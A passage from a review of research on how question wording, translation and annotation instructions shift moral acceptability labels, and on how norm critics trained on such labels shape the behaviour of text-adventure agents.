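When people look for the cause of a harm and find it elsewhere, they can blame a would-be wrongdoer less than if no harm had occurred. In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. People blamed Jenny markedly less than when nobody got hurt, but rated her act only slightly less wrong. In another story, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that they will kill him. The share of participants who would have given the runner no prison time was 19.5 per cent when the rival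 was unharmed and 34.5 per cent when he died from hazelnuts already in the salad. The gap was larger in a second sample, at 16 against 45 per cent.

Cushman's explanation is that a harmful outcome makes people look for whoever caused it, and some of them stop considering the attempt once they find another cause. The same could happen when people vote on who is in the wrong in a quarrel. If a wedding guest unplugs the fridge to spoil the cake, but the caterer drops the cake first, voters might decide that the caterer is in the wrong. The same people would probably say that unplugging the fridge was wrong if they were asked about it.

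### Four adjectives and fifteen stories

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) looked for wording effects in a wider range of stories in *Wording effects in moral judgments*. They had 740 Mechanical Turk workers read 15 stories about runaway trains, victimless offences such as incest and cannibalism, a lost wallet, sex in public, deceit, dangerous driving and disgusting eating habits. Workers rated their agreement with statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. Each worker saw the same adjective in all 15 stories, either "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with or without "morally" in front of it.

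| Wording | Average rating (9 = most unacceptable) |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 |
| With "morally" | 5.57 |
| Without "morally" | 5.76 |

Generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, was 0.019 for the adjective and 0.008 for "morally". The order in which workers read the stories had a larger effect, at 0.040.

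The choice of adjective affected ratings mainly in a few kinds of story. Workers rated victimless offences 5.60 when the word was "blameworthy" and between 6.17 and 6.31 when it was "wrong", "inappropriate" or "forbidden". They rated disgusting eating at about 4.0 for "wrong" and 4.1 for "inappropriate", but 3.4 for "forbidden" and "blameworthy". The researchers found no effect of wording for the stories about deceit, dangerous driving, the wallet and public sex.

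O'Hara and colleagues conclude that psychologists can legitimately compare studies that use different words. But they advise researchers to use similar terms if the strength of a judgment matters, and not to treat wrongness and blame as the same concept. They also acknowledge that having each person judge so many varied stories may have hidden some differences. Malle gives two more reasons the study might have missed them. All the actions had already happened, which may have led people to read "forbidden" as "wrong", and everyone answered on a graded scale, even for words that people mostly use as all or nothing.

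In O'Hara and colleagues' study, the average rating for a story about eating disgustingly in public was 5.52 when the question left out "morally" and 4.44 when it included the word, on a scale with a midpoint of 5. If a dataset labeled this act acceptable or unacceptable according to its average rating, adding "morally" would change the label. O'Hara and colleagues say that wording changed only the strength of people's judgments of disgusting and victimless acts, because the averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint. That is true of the averages for each group of stories, but not of the average for this story.

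Even a small average effect of wording can matter for disputed items, which help show which standard annotators are applying. The gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" was 0.36 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, since individual ratings of a story typically had a standard deviation of around 2.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would turn an even split among annotators into 56 against 44 per cent, but would only reduce a 90 per cent majority against a flagrant act to 87 per cent.

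### Does the law affect some words more than others?

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, suspected that O'Hara and colleagues had overlooked the law. They reasoned that words such as "impermissible" may refer partly to what is legal, and that most of the stories had clear legal implications, while those about eating and incest did not.

The study recruited 660 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each three versions of a dilemma in which someone must decide whether to commit a small moral offence to prevent a greater harm. The versions differed only in whether the act was described as legal, described as punishable by four years in jail, or presented without mention of the law. Each participant answered with every term, unlike the workers in the earlier study. The abstract mentions seven terms, but the method section lists six: wrong, blame, impermissible,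 unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action.

Average condemnation on a seven-point scale was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the story didn't mention the law, and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The law affected ratings for every term, but by different amounts.

| Term | Effect of legal status (eta squared) |
|---|---|
| Impermissible | 0.031 |
| Unacceptable | 0.018 |
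| Blame | 0.018 |
| Should | 0.018 |
| Wrong | 0.015 |
| Best action | 0.015 |

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal describe the law's effect on ratings of "impermissible" as almost twice as large as its effect on any other term. That comparison uses eta squared, which is based on squared differences. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the law moved "impermissible" only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as far as the other terms. The difference between terms was not significant when they analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant, so it may not hold for other dilemmas.

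The findings of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies tested different things. O'Hara and colleagues tested whether different words produce different average ratings, while Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal tested whether a change in the law affects ratings differently depending on the word. Two words can have the same average across legal and illegal acts even if the law affects one of them more. Both studies found small effects and suggest that wording matters most for acts that no formal rule covers. They disagree mainly about whether small differences are worth attention. These differences often don't matter when comparing the results of psychology experiments, but a word whose ratings depend more on the law is a poor choice for a norm critic meant to distinguish wrongness from illegality.

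"Unacceptable" did not share the extra sensitivity to the law that "impermissible" showed, although Malle puts "acceptable" and "permissible" in the same class. On this evidence, people's answers about whether an act is unacceptable reflect the law little more than their answers about whether it is wrong.

People also judged the small offence more harshly when asked whether the person should commit it, or whether it was the best action, than when the question used any other term. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal think participants were protecting their reputations, since people who readily sacrifice one interest for another can seem cold. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks the offence is allowed but not required will agree that it is permissible but deny that the person should do it.

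### What "acceptable" leaves open

Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, use a case that closely resembles the blender. Early on a Sunday, Sam mows his lawn even though he knows that it will probably wake the neighbours, because it is his property and mowing later would be inconvenient. An annotator who labels this "acceptable" could mean any of four things:

- Sam is permitted to mow, because he may do as he likes on his own lawn.
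- The neighbours should tolerate it, although Sam ought to have waited.
- Mowing then is not bad, since nobody is seriously harmed.
- The annotator approves, perhaps because a tidy lawn is good for the street.

Only the first two are compatible with thinking badly of Sam. "Unacceptable" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that Sam had no right to mow or only that he was inconsiderate.

Murray and colleagues tested whether people separate these judgments. In their first experiment, 311 participants read stories about a passenger asked to swap seats so newlyweds can sit together, a possible kidney donor, and the winner of an office raffle. Each story had a generous version and a less generous one. Participants rated the choice from 0 to 100 on three scales: bad to good, impermissible to permissible, and optional to obligatory. The table gives the averages for the first two scales, converted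 back from the centred scores in the paper.

| Choice | Bad (0) to good (100) | Impermissible (0) to permissible (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Less generous | 36 | 62 |
| Generous | 86 | 82 |

On average, people thought the less generous choice was bad but permissible. If researchers turned these averages into binary labels, keeping the lawn mower running would probably count as "bad" on one form and "acceptable" on another, without any change in people's opinion of it. In later experiments, judgments about a person's rights predicted whether people found an act permissible, while judgments about character predicted whether they found it wrong.

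Murray and colleagues take this as evidence that an act can be both wrong and permissible, and suggest that earlier studies missed the difference because they used the wrong kind of story. The first experiment supports a weaker claim, because its scale ran from "bad" to "good". In Malle's terms, it separates evaluations from norm judgments, which is less surprising than separating norm judgments from judgments of wrongness.

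A binary label, like the top rating in MM-SCALE, groups acts that are merely allowed, such as wearing a hat, with acts that deserve praise, such as giving a kidney to a cousin. It also groups optional acts with required ones, such as repaying a loan. Logicians define "permissible" as "not forbidden", so required acts are also permissible. Asking whether it is also permissible not to do the act can separate required acts from optional ones.

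| Is it acceptable to do it? | Is it acceptable not to do it? | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Required | Repaying a loan |
| Yes | Yes | Optional | Giving a kidney, or wearing a hat |
| No | Yes | Forbidden | Stealing |

Donating a kidney and wearing a hat still share a row, and separating them requires a third question about how good the act is. A norm critic trained only on answers to the first question gives an agent no reason to prefer donating a kidney to wearing a hat. It also gives the agent no reason to repay a loan unless the dataset contains "I didn't repay the loan" as well.

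People do not follow the logicians' definition consistently either. O'Hara and colleagues cite survey research showing that respondents are reluctant to "forbid" something they will readily "not allow". A form that offers "forbidden" as its negative answer may therefore collect fewer negative labels than one that offers "not acceptable".

### Translating "immoral"

Translation can change a label even more. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) compared the English word "immoral" with its standard Chinese translation, *bu daode*. To check the translation, they asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 all chose it over a word that can also mean "evil".

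Researchers first asked 612 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China to give examples of what a "really immoral" person does. The Canadians and Australians often mentioned serious crimes, while the mainland Chinese often mentioned uncivilised behaviour. New groups then sorted 26 of the behaviours into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all".

| Behaviour | Called immoral by Beijing students | Called immoral by Canadian and Australian students |
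|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 70% | 11% |
| Killing a person | 42% | 81% |

The other 58 per cent in Beijing all called killing wrong but thought "immoral" was not the best word for it, perhaps because they regarded murder as a matter for the law. A form that offered only "immoral" and "not immoral" would have hidden this, and the majority label in Beijing could well have been "immoral" for spitting and "not immoral" for murder.

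A third study tested whether harm or incivility better explains which behaviours people call immoral. Among Americans, the share who called a behaviour immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harm rating and 0.75 with its incivility rating. Among mainland Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83. The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80, so they differed mostly in which behaviours they called immoral.

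Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked at how far "immoral" and its counterparts in Chinese (*bu daode*) and Lithuanian overlap with bad manners. They asked some participants to list immoral behaviours and others to list "uncultured" ones. In Chinese, seven of the ten most common answers appeared on both lists, including being loud, littering and spitting. Three did in Lithuanian, and only one, stealing, did in English. Killing was the most common American example of immorality, given by 82 per cent, but only one of the 57 people who listed *bu daode* behaviours mentioned it.

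The researchers also tried two other Chinese terms. For *bu lunli*, which concerns proper human relationships, people's answers included disrespect for parents and adultery, and only two of the top ten matched the American list of immoral acts. For *bu hefa*, "illegal", four matched: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. Dranseika and colleagues reject both terms as translations of "immoral".

Lists like these show which examples come to mind first, but someone who thinks of spitting before murder may still consider murder far worse. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019), in *Beyond the Moral Domain*, therefore asked Chinese participants to evaluate particular violations. Participants held firm convictions about breaches of cultured behaviour as well as about moral violations. How uncultured an act seemed best predicted these convictions, though harm and unfairness also contributed. The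 difference between the languages thus seems to go beyond vocabulary. Buchtel and colleagues' results for Hong Kong students also suggest this, since those students answered in Chinese but fell between the Beijing and Western students.

"Wrong" may be a safer word to translate than "immoral" in a multilingual acceptability dataset, because everyone in the Beijing sample who didn't call killing immoral still called it wrong. But the Chinese option they chose reads "wrong / not good", so it also covers acts that people merely think badly of, such as Sam's mowing.

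## How instructions change the labels and the models trained on them

Replacing one word on a form usually shifts moral ratings only slightly. The instructions around the question can change labels much more, because they determine whether annotators give an opinion, apply a rule or report a fact.

### Four meanings of "descriptive"

Researchers use the word "descriptive" for different things, which makes research on annotation instructions confusing to read. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses it for instructions that ask annotators for their own opinions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) uses it for labels that record facts, such as whether a dog is large. Cialdini and colleagues use "descriptive norm" to mean what people commonly do. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive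 in the sense of descriptive ethics.

| Term | Who calls it "descriptive" | What it would record about the blender |
|---|---|---|
| Own-view instructions | Röttger and colleagues | Whether each annotator personally objects to it |
| Feature labels | Balagopalan and colleagues | Whether it is loud and whether people are asleep nearby |
| Descriptive norm | Cialdini and colleagues | How many households run one at 5am |
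| Descriptive ethics | Jiang and colleagues | What people in some group believe about it |

Röttger and colleagues link instructions that ask for annotators' own views to descriptive ethics. The two often go together, but descriptive ethics doesn't require the annotators' own views. A researcher could also study a religious group's morality by having outsiders apply its written code.

### Own views and written guidelines

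Own-view instructions make annotation a survey, so differences between annotators are part of the result. Under guideline instructions, which Röttger and colleagues call "prescriptive", annotators apply a stated rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher comparing people's beliefs about hate speech needs annotators' own views, while a company training a model to apply its content policy needs labels that follow the policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should choose one approach, because labels collected without a choice neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently. They reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse, and two did not clearly fit either approach.

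To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in Britain to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The own-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what other people might think. The guideline group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", using detailed written criteria and disregarding their own feelings. The third group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

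| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. The own-view group's two figures imply that chance alone would give about 67 per cent agreement, which would happen if about 80 per cent of the group's answers were the same. For the guideline group, that share of identical answers is about 83 per cent. So the guidelines probably had little effect on how many posts workers called hateful, but made workers far more consistent about which ones.

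Workers given the short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their own views, and about much the same posts, so they were probably still giving their own views. Many moral datasets, including Social Chemistry, define their labels just as briefly, and their workers may well judge by their own standards too.

Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the gap. In the prompts printed in the paper, only the guideline group was told to disregard their feelings, so some of the effect may come from that instruction and not from the detailed criteria. Röttger and colleagues also picked only posts that had split earlier annotators two to one, and annotators giving their own views would probably agree more on ordinary posts.

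High agreement under guidelines shows that annotators understood a rule and applied it consistently, but not that the rule is right or even that they believe it. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to mark an act unacceptable if it is louder than conversation and happens before 7am. They will agree that running a blender at 5am is unacceptable, and they will agree just as firmly that screaming for help at 5am is unacceptable, though all of them may find the second label absurd. We have to examine the rule to find out whether such labels measure wrongness. Röttger and colleagues count it as an advantage that the rule is written down, because outsiders can read it and object.

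Annotators can also agree without following the guidelines. In one part of *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two people labeled sentences as subjective or objective using 12 written criteria. As the work went on, both relied more on their own judgment and consulted the criteria mainly for difficult sentences. Another two people recorded which criteria applied to each sentence, and the researchers worked out the labels from those records. On the first 100 sentences, this second pair's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.46 for the resulting labels but only 0.29 for the criteria. On the next 100, it was 0.58 for the labels and 0.39 for the criteria. Two people per method is a very small sample, but the results show that people using the same guidelines can arrive at the same label for different reasons.

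One difficulty with own-view instructions is finding enough annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and mention a study of toxic language that had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger effort in which 3,603 people in five countries compared chatbot responses by their own opinions instead of an external rubric.

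### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Developers who have a written rule can ask annotators whether something breaks it, or ask only about the facts and work out the violation themselves. If a forum bans obscene language, they can ask "Does this comment break the rule?" or "Is this comment obscene?" Balagopalan and colleagues found that the two questions are not interchangeable, even though they seem to be.

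They wrote four rules, each with three features, and an object broke a rule if it had any of that rule's features. The last column of the table gives the average absolute difference between the two methods in the percentage of workers whose answers implied a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 |
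| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 |
| Dogs in flats | Large; badly groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | About 10 |

Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image or comment under each method. To collect feature labels, the researchers asked workers whether each of the three features was present, without showing them the rule, and counted a violation if a worker answered yes to any of them. Other workers read the rule, judged whether the image or comment broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

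Feature labels produced more violations than direct judgments did in all four settings, by less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, workers were more likely to report the feature when they were not judging a violation.

Combining three answers can magnify a small difference of this kind. Suppose workers say yes to each of three doubtful features 10 per cent of the time when asked about facts and 5 per cent of the time when judging a violation. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, for the factual questions and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, for the violation judgments.

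Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object separately. The share of objects with significantly different labels under the two methods ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals. Among meals on which the feature labels were divided, the share was 63 per cent. Tests at the 5 per cent level can flag up to about one object in 20 by chance, so the 3.5 per cent figure does little by itself to show a difference. The evidence for comments comes from the averages.

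The labels may have differed because workers who read the rule knew more about the situation. To test this, the researchers told another group the purpose, such as finding clothes that people could wear in an office or school, but still asked only about features. These labels also differed from the direct judgments in all four settings. For meals and dogs, stating the purpose did not significantly change the feature labels. Asking about compliance instead of violation also had no significant effect, nor did asking for the verdict before rather than after the features.

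They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose a worker thinks that an outfit breaks the dress code with probability *p*, that wrongly reporting a violation has a cost *a*, and that missing one has a cost *b*. Reporting is the better choice if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, that is, if

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the worker should report a violation whenever *p* is above one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, *p* has to be above two thirds, so more doubtful cases pass. This fits the overall pattern, but nobody measured how bad each mistake is. The gap was also larger for meals than for clothes, which is a little awkward for this explanation because a verdict on an outfit judges a person more directly.

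The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image model, and ALBERT, a small language model, on each set of labels. They then tested the models on new objects, using direct judgments as the correct answers. In every setting, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more objects as violations. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the training labels, or to discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

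In the forum setting, training ALBERT on direct judgments instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent. Switching to BERT, a larger model, while keeping the feature labels improved accuracy by only 2.1 per cent, although results for comments varied a lot between training runs. Both models are tiny by current standards, but a stronger model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reproduce the feature labels more exactly, including the extra violations.

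These violations are extra only if the direct judgments are the right standard. A school that wants its dress code applied to the letter might prefer the feature labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous.

Their results don't show how large the gap would be for acceptability labels, or even which direction it would go. None of the four rules was a moral one, and the researchers deliberately left out features that depend on a person's intentions, which matter a great deal to moral judgment. They also chose objects that arguably had at least one of the features, so a random sample would probably show a smaller difference. Still, feature labels could mislead a moral critic. If annotators recorded only whether an act causes pain, and a developer computed "wrong" from their answers, painful dental treatment would be labeled wrong.

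Researchers still compute verdicts from features, now often using a model as the annotator. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had GPT-4.1 score posts on six features, then used the scores to determine whether each post broke each of three moderation criteria. They checked a sample of the derived labels against human judgments, a sensible precaution given what Balagopalan and colleagues found.

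### The nearest experiments on moral labels

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people different instructions for the same moral items and then trained models on each set of labels, though several studies come close to part of this.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people relabel 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part. They asked annotators to judge each scenario as stated, without inventing facts, and to focus on ethics, considering legality or etiquette only if directly relevant. Three people labelled each item, and they agreed on the verdict 88 per cent of the time. When annotators judged a commonsense scenario to be wrong, they also chose from ten moral principles, such as harm, justice and gratitude. The average overlap between two people's choices was 0.42, where overlap is the number of principles both chose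 divided by the number that either chose.

Some of this difference arises because two people are more likely to match on a yes-or-no answer than on a selection from ten principles. The 88 per cent also covers all five parts of the benchmark, while the 0.42 covers only one. Nobody labelled the same items without the instruction about law and etiquette, so the study can't show whether that instruction changed any verdicts.

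*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two prompts, each worded in two ways with the same meaning. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but only two participants (about 13 per cent) shifted by 15 points or more on either prompt. This is weak evidence, because either those two changed their ratings by a very large amount or the figures contain a mistake.

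An older experiment did train models on the results, but it was about hate speech. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 American workers the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and varied only the layout of the task. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, workers marked 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech and 51.6 per cent as offensive. When they labelled a whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language, the figures were 33.5 and 54.4 per cent.

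The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on the labels from each of five layouts. On predictions of offensive language, the model trained on the one-screen labels agreed with the other models at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The effect on accuracy was smaller. On a test set that combined all five layouts, the one-screen model scored 77.2 per cent and the others scored 79.2 to 80.2 per cent. Changing the question from "what do you think?" to "what does the rule require?" should have a larger effect than changing the layout, but this is a guess that has not been tested on moral items.

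How researchers combine people's ratings also affects the models trained on them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned on ratings combined in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity most, closely followed by averaging, while majority voting and requiring full consensus reduced it less. Other recent work varies the instructions given to models instead of people. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for example, more detailed moderation rules led every model to flag fewer randomly chosen posts.

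### Choices that fix the construct

Builders of a moral dataset have to decide whose view they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that people might have when developers use their judgments to train chatbots. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about the facts or the community's views, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public.

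These roles call for different questions. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that workers are standing in for the designers. Workers asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are reporting on community opinion, while those asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" are deciding what the system should be able to produce. Designers can overrule workers who are standing in for them. But if the workers represent the public, the designers need a random or representative sample and shouldn't treat disagreement as poor work.

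The form also has to name a standard, which helps only if annotators can distinguish it from other standards. Liga and colleagues' five annotators seem to have done this. They compared pairs of short phrases and rated how far the difference was a matter of morality, self-interest, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, each on its own scale from 0 to 3. Among the pairs the researchers kept, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. Dropping pairs that failed their checks sharpened this contrast, but they dropped only 9 of 89 moral pairs and 6 of 113 others. They had also written each pair to involve a single kind of standard. Distinguishing standards would be harder for an act such as theft, which violates several at once.

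Asking for reasons shows whether people who give the same verdict applied the same standard, but annotators who choose a verdict first may then look for a criterion to fit it. Ruggeri and colleagues prevent this by hiding the final labels from annotators. The verdict is then computed from the criteria, as a feature label is, and may be harsher than the one the annotator would have given directly. Asking for both the verdict and the reasons on one form avoids this problem, but some of the reasons may be rationalisations. Recording criteria also takes longer, at about 150 minutes per 100 sentences in Ruggeri and colleagues' study, compared with 60 for labels alone.

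Forms often handle uncertainty worst, with a single middle option for several kinds of doubt. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined a benchmark of 2,615 stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Language models must answer whether an action is acceptable with yes, no or "neither". The benchmark's builders meant "neither" for stories paired with a rule from another culture, which didn't apply, but the question didn't explain this, so a model could take "neither" to mean that the case was ambiguous.

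When shown the rule, the models recognised 47 per cent of the "neither" stories on average. Defining the option raised this to about 80 per cent, but a vague sentence permitting the answer raised it to 66 per cent, so more than half of the gain may have come simply from permitting the answer. The definition also reduced accuracy on the other stories by 13 percentage points. Human annotators might respond differently, but they face the same ambiguity whenever a form offers "neutral" without defining it.

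Two forms for the item "I ran my blender at 5am in my flat" show how these choices combine. One is meant to measure moral wrongness, and the other measures compliance with imaginary house rules.

| Choice | Form for moral wrongness | Form for house rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view | "In your own opinion, whatever others would say" | "Under rule 4, whatever you think of it" |
| Which standard | "Was this morally wrong, leaving aside manners, house rules and the law?" | "Did this break the ban on noisy appliances between 11pm and 7am?" |
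| Which reasons | It disturbs people's sleep; it shows contempt for them; another reason | The appliance was noisy; it was running during the banned hours |
| How uncertainty is recorded | "It depends on something the description leaves out"; "I know enough but can't decide" | "I can't tell whether it was noisy enough"; "The rule doesn't cover this" |

Suppose 100 workers fill in each form. On the first, 95 might report a violation of the house rules. On the moral question, perhaps 35 would call the act wrong, 20 would call it not wrong, 40 would say it depends, mostly on how thin the walls are, and 5 couldn't decide. If the only options were "wrong" and "not wrong", those 40 would have to guess how thin the walls are, and their guesses would look like moral disagreement.

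The builders could then test both forms on the version of the item where all the neighbours are away. Nearly all the "wrong" answers should disappear from the moral form, while the number of reported violations should hardly change. If many workers still call the act morally wrong, they are probably applying the rule despite the instructions, and a norm critic trained on their answers would learn to apply it too.

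## What trained critics and language models respond to

One way to steer an agent with a norm critic, called reward shaping, is to subtract the critic's score from the reward for the task:

*r′* = *r* − *λw*

Here *r* is the task reward, *w* is the critic's wrongness score between 0 and 1, and *λ* is a weight that the developer chooses.

Suppose an agent has to get a message to people asleep in a burning house. It gets a task reward of 1 for shouting until everyone wakes, or 0.6 for leaving a polite note. One critic has learned from its labels to judge politeness, and another has learned to judge harm. With a weight of 1, the rewards are as follows.

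| Action | Task reward | Politeness critic's score | Resulting reward | Harm critic's score | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave a note | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

With the politeness critic the note wins by 0.6 to 0.5, and with the harm critic shouting wins by 1 to −0.3.

The agent's behaviour doesn't always show which critic the developer used. With the politeness critic, shouting still wins if 1 − 0.5*λ* is greater than 0.6, which is true for any weight below 0.8. At a weight of 0.5, the agent shouts with either critic. If the developer then raised the weight to 1 to make the agent more careful, an agent with the politeness critic would leave a note in a burning house instead of shouting.

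### Critics in text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested a norm critic on agents that play text adventures, games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. They used 25 games by Infocom, a 1980s publisher. To score the agents' behaviour, a team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and marking the morally relevant events. They labelled each event as good or bad and as affecting the player or others, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. According to these annotations, 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions in expert solutions were immoral.

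The critic was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned on the commonsense labels in ETHICS. In the main experiments, the researchers didn't change the reward. They changed *Q*(*c*, *a*), the agent's estimate of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action *a* in situation *c*:

*Q′*(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − 10 if *f*(*a*) > *τ*, and *Q*(*c*, *a*) otherwise

Here *f*(*a*) is the critic's score and *τ* is a threshold. The penalty of 10 is large enough to effectively ban every action that scores above the threshold. In the fire example, using the politeness critic with a threshold of 0.4 would effectively ban shouting.

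The score depends on *a* but not on *c*. The critic's only input was the word "I" followed by the command, as in "I take the keys." Even if the labels had measured wrongness perfectly, this critic would have given the same score to stealing a stranger's car keys and to taking a drunk neighbour's.

The table compares several versions of the agent. The immorality score is the total severity of the agent's immoral actions towards others in an episode.

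| What steered the agent | Immorality score | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Critic trained on commonsense labels, as a ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The same critic, subtracting 0.5 from the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Critic trained on utilitarian labels, as a ban | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| The annotations themselves, as a ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The commonsense critic reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text also gives a figure of 64 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.)

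Hendrycks and colleagues tested the critic on a difficult set of ETHICS test items, where it answered 63.4 per cent correctly, and compared it with an agent steered by the annotations. The comparison shows how much a better critic could improve behaviour, though the annotation-steered agent's score was bound to be close to zero because the same annotations decided what to ban and what to count. Neither check shows which construct the critic had learned. The students marked an event if any of five traditions, including jurisprudence, utilitarianism and ordinary morality, treated it as morally relevant, so a critic that had learned only the law could have done well by blocking theft and murder.

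The result for the utilitarian critic is more informative because it came from changing the labels. This critic was trained on workers' rankings of how pleasant scenarios are. It let through more immoral actions overall than the commonsense critic but fewer of the most severe ones (a score of 0.040 versus 0.054). The difference is small and both critics were imperfect, but it suggests that labels for different constructs can change which wrongs an agent commits as well as how many.

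Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used the same games with Delphi as the critic. Running a model with 11 billion parameters at every move would have been too slow, so they used Delphi's scores to train a small model that suggests moves. The small model learned from transcripts of people and programs playing other games, and each move counted in training in proportion to

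1 − *P*(bad | *c*, *a*)

where *P* is the probability that Delphi assigned to "bad". If Delphi gave a move a 90 per cent chance of being bad, the move counted one tenth as much as a harmless one. Unlike the RoBERTa critic, Delphi also received the situation, in the form of the game's last two descriptions.

The resulting agent had a harmfulness score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the earlier method, and got slightly further in the games. These scores ignore severity, so they can't be compared with those in the table. The paper describes the improvement as 25 per cent, which is correct for harm per unit of progress, but harm itself fell by 15 per cent. When the researchers reversed Delphi's influence, so that training favoured moves it scored as bad, harmfulness rose to 2.20. Delphi's scores therefore tracked the annotations to some degree.

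Subtracting a penalty from the reward, as in the fire example, worked less well. Harmfulness was 1.53, and the agent completed 2.45 per cent of the games instead of 3.76 per cent. This version used a smaller Delphi for the penalty, which may explain some of the difference.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the annotations used to score the agents. They showed Mechanical Turk workers 210 moments that the students had marked, each with the preceding 15 turns of the game, and collected five opinions on each. The workers considered 81 per cent of them morally relevant, and agreed with the students on whether the action was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but on all three labels only 24 per cent of the time. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the students judged actions without their context, so breaking into a house always counted as bad. Because of these results, the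 researchers stopped counting severity.

This was a useful check on the scoring, but it didn't test whether Delphi's own scores reflected morals or manners. The researchers seem to have been aware of the difference, because they say in a footnote that their aim is more accurately called "social" value alignment than "moral" value alignment, since Delphi supplies knowledge of social norms. A direct test would need moments in a game where morals and manners conflict, such as a chance to interrupt a duke's speech to warn that the ceiling is about to fall.

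### Giving Delphi a questionnaire

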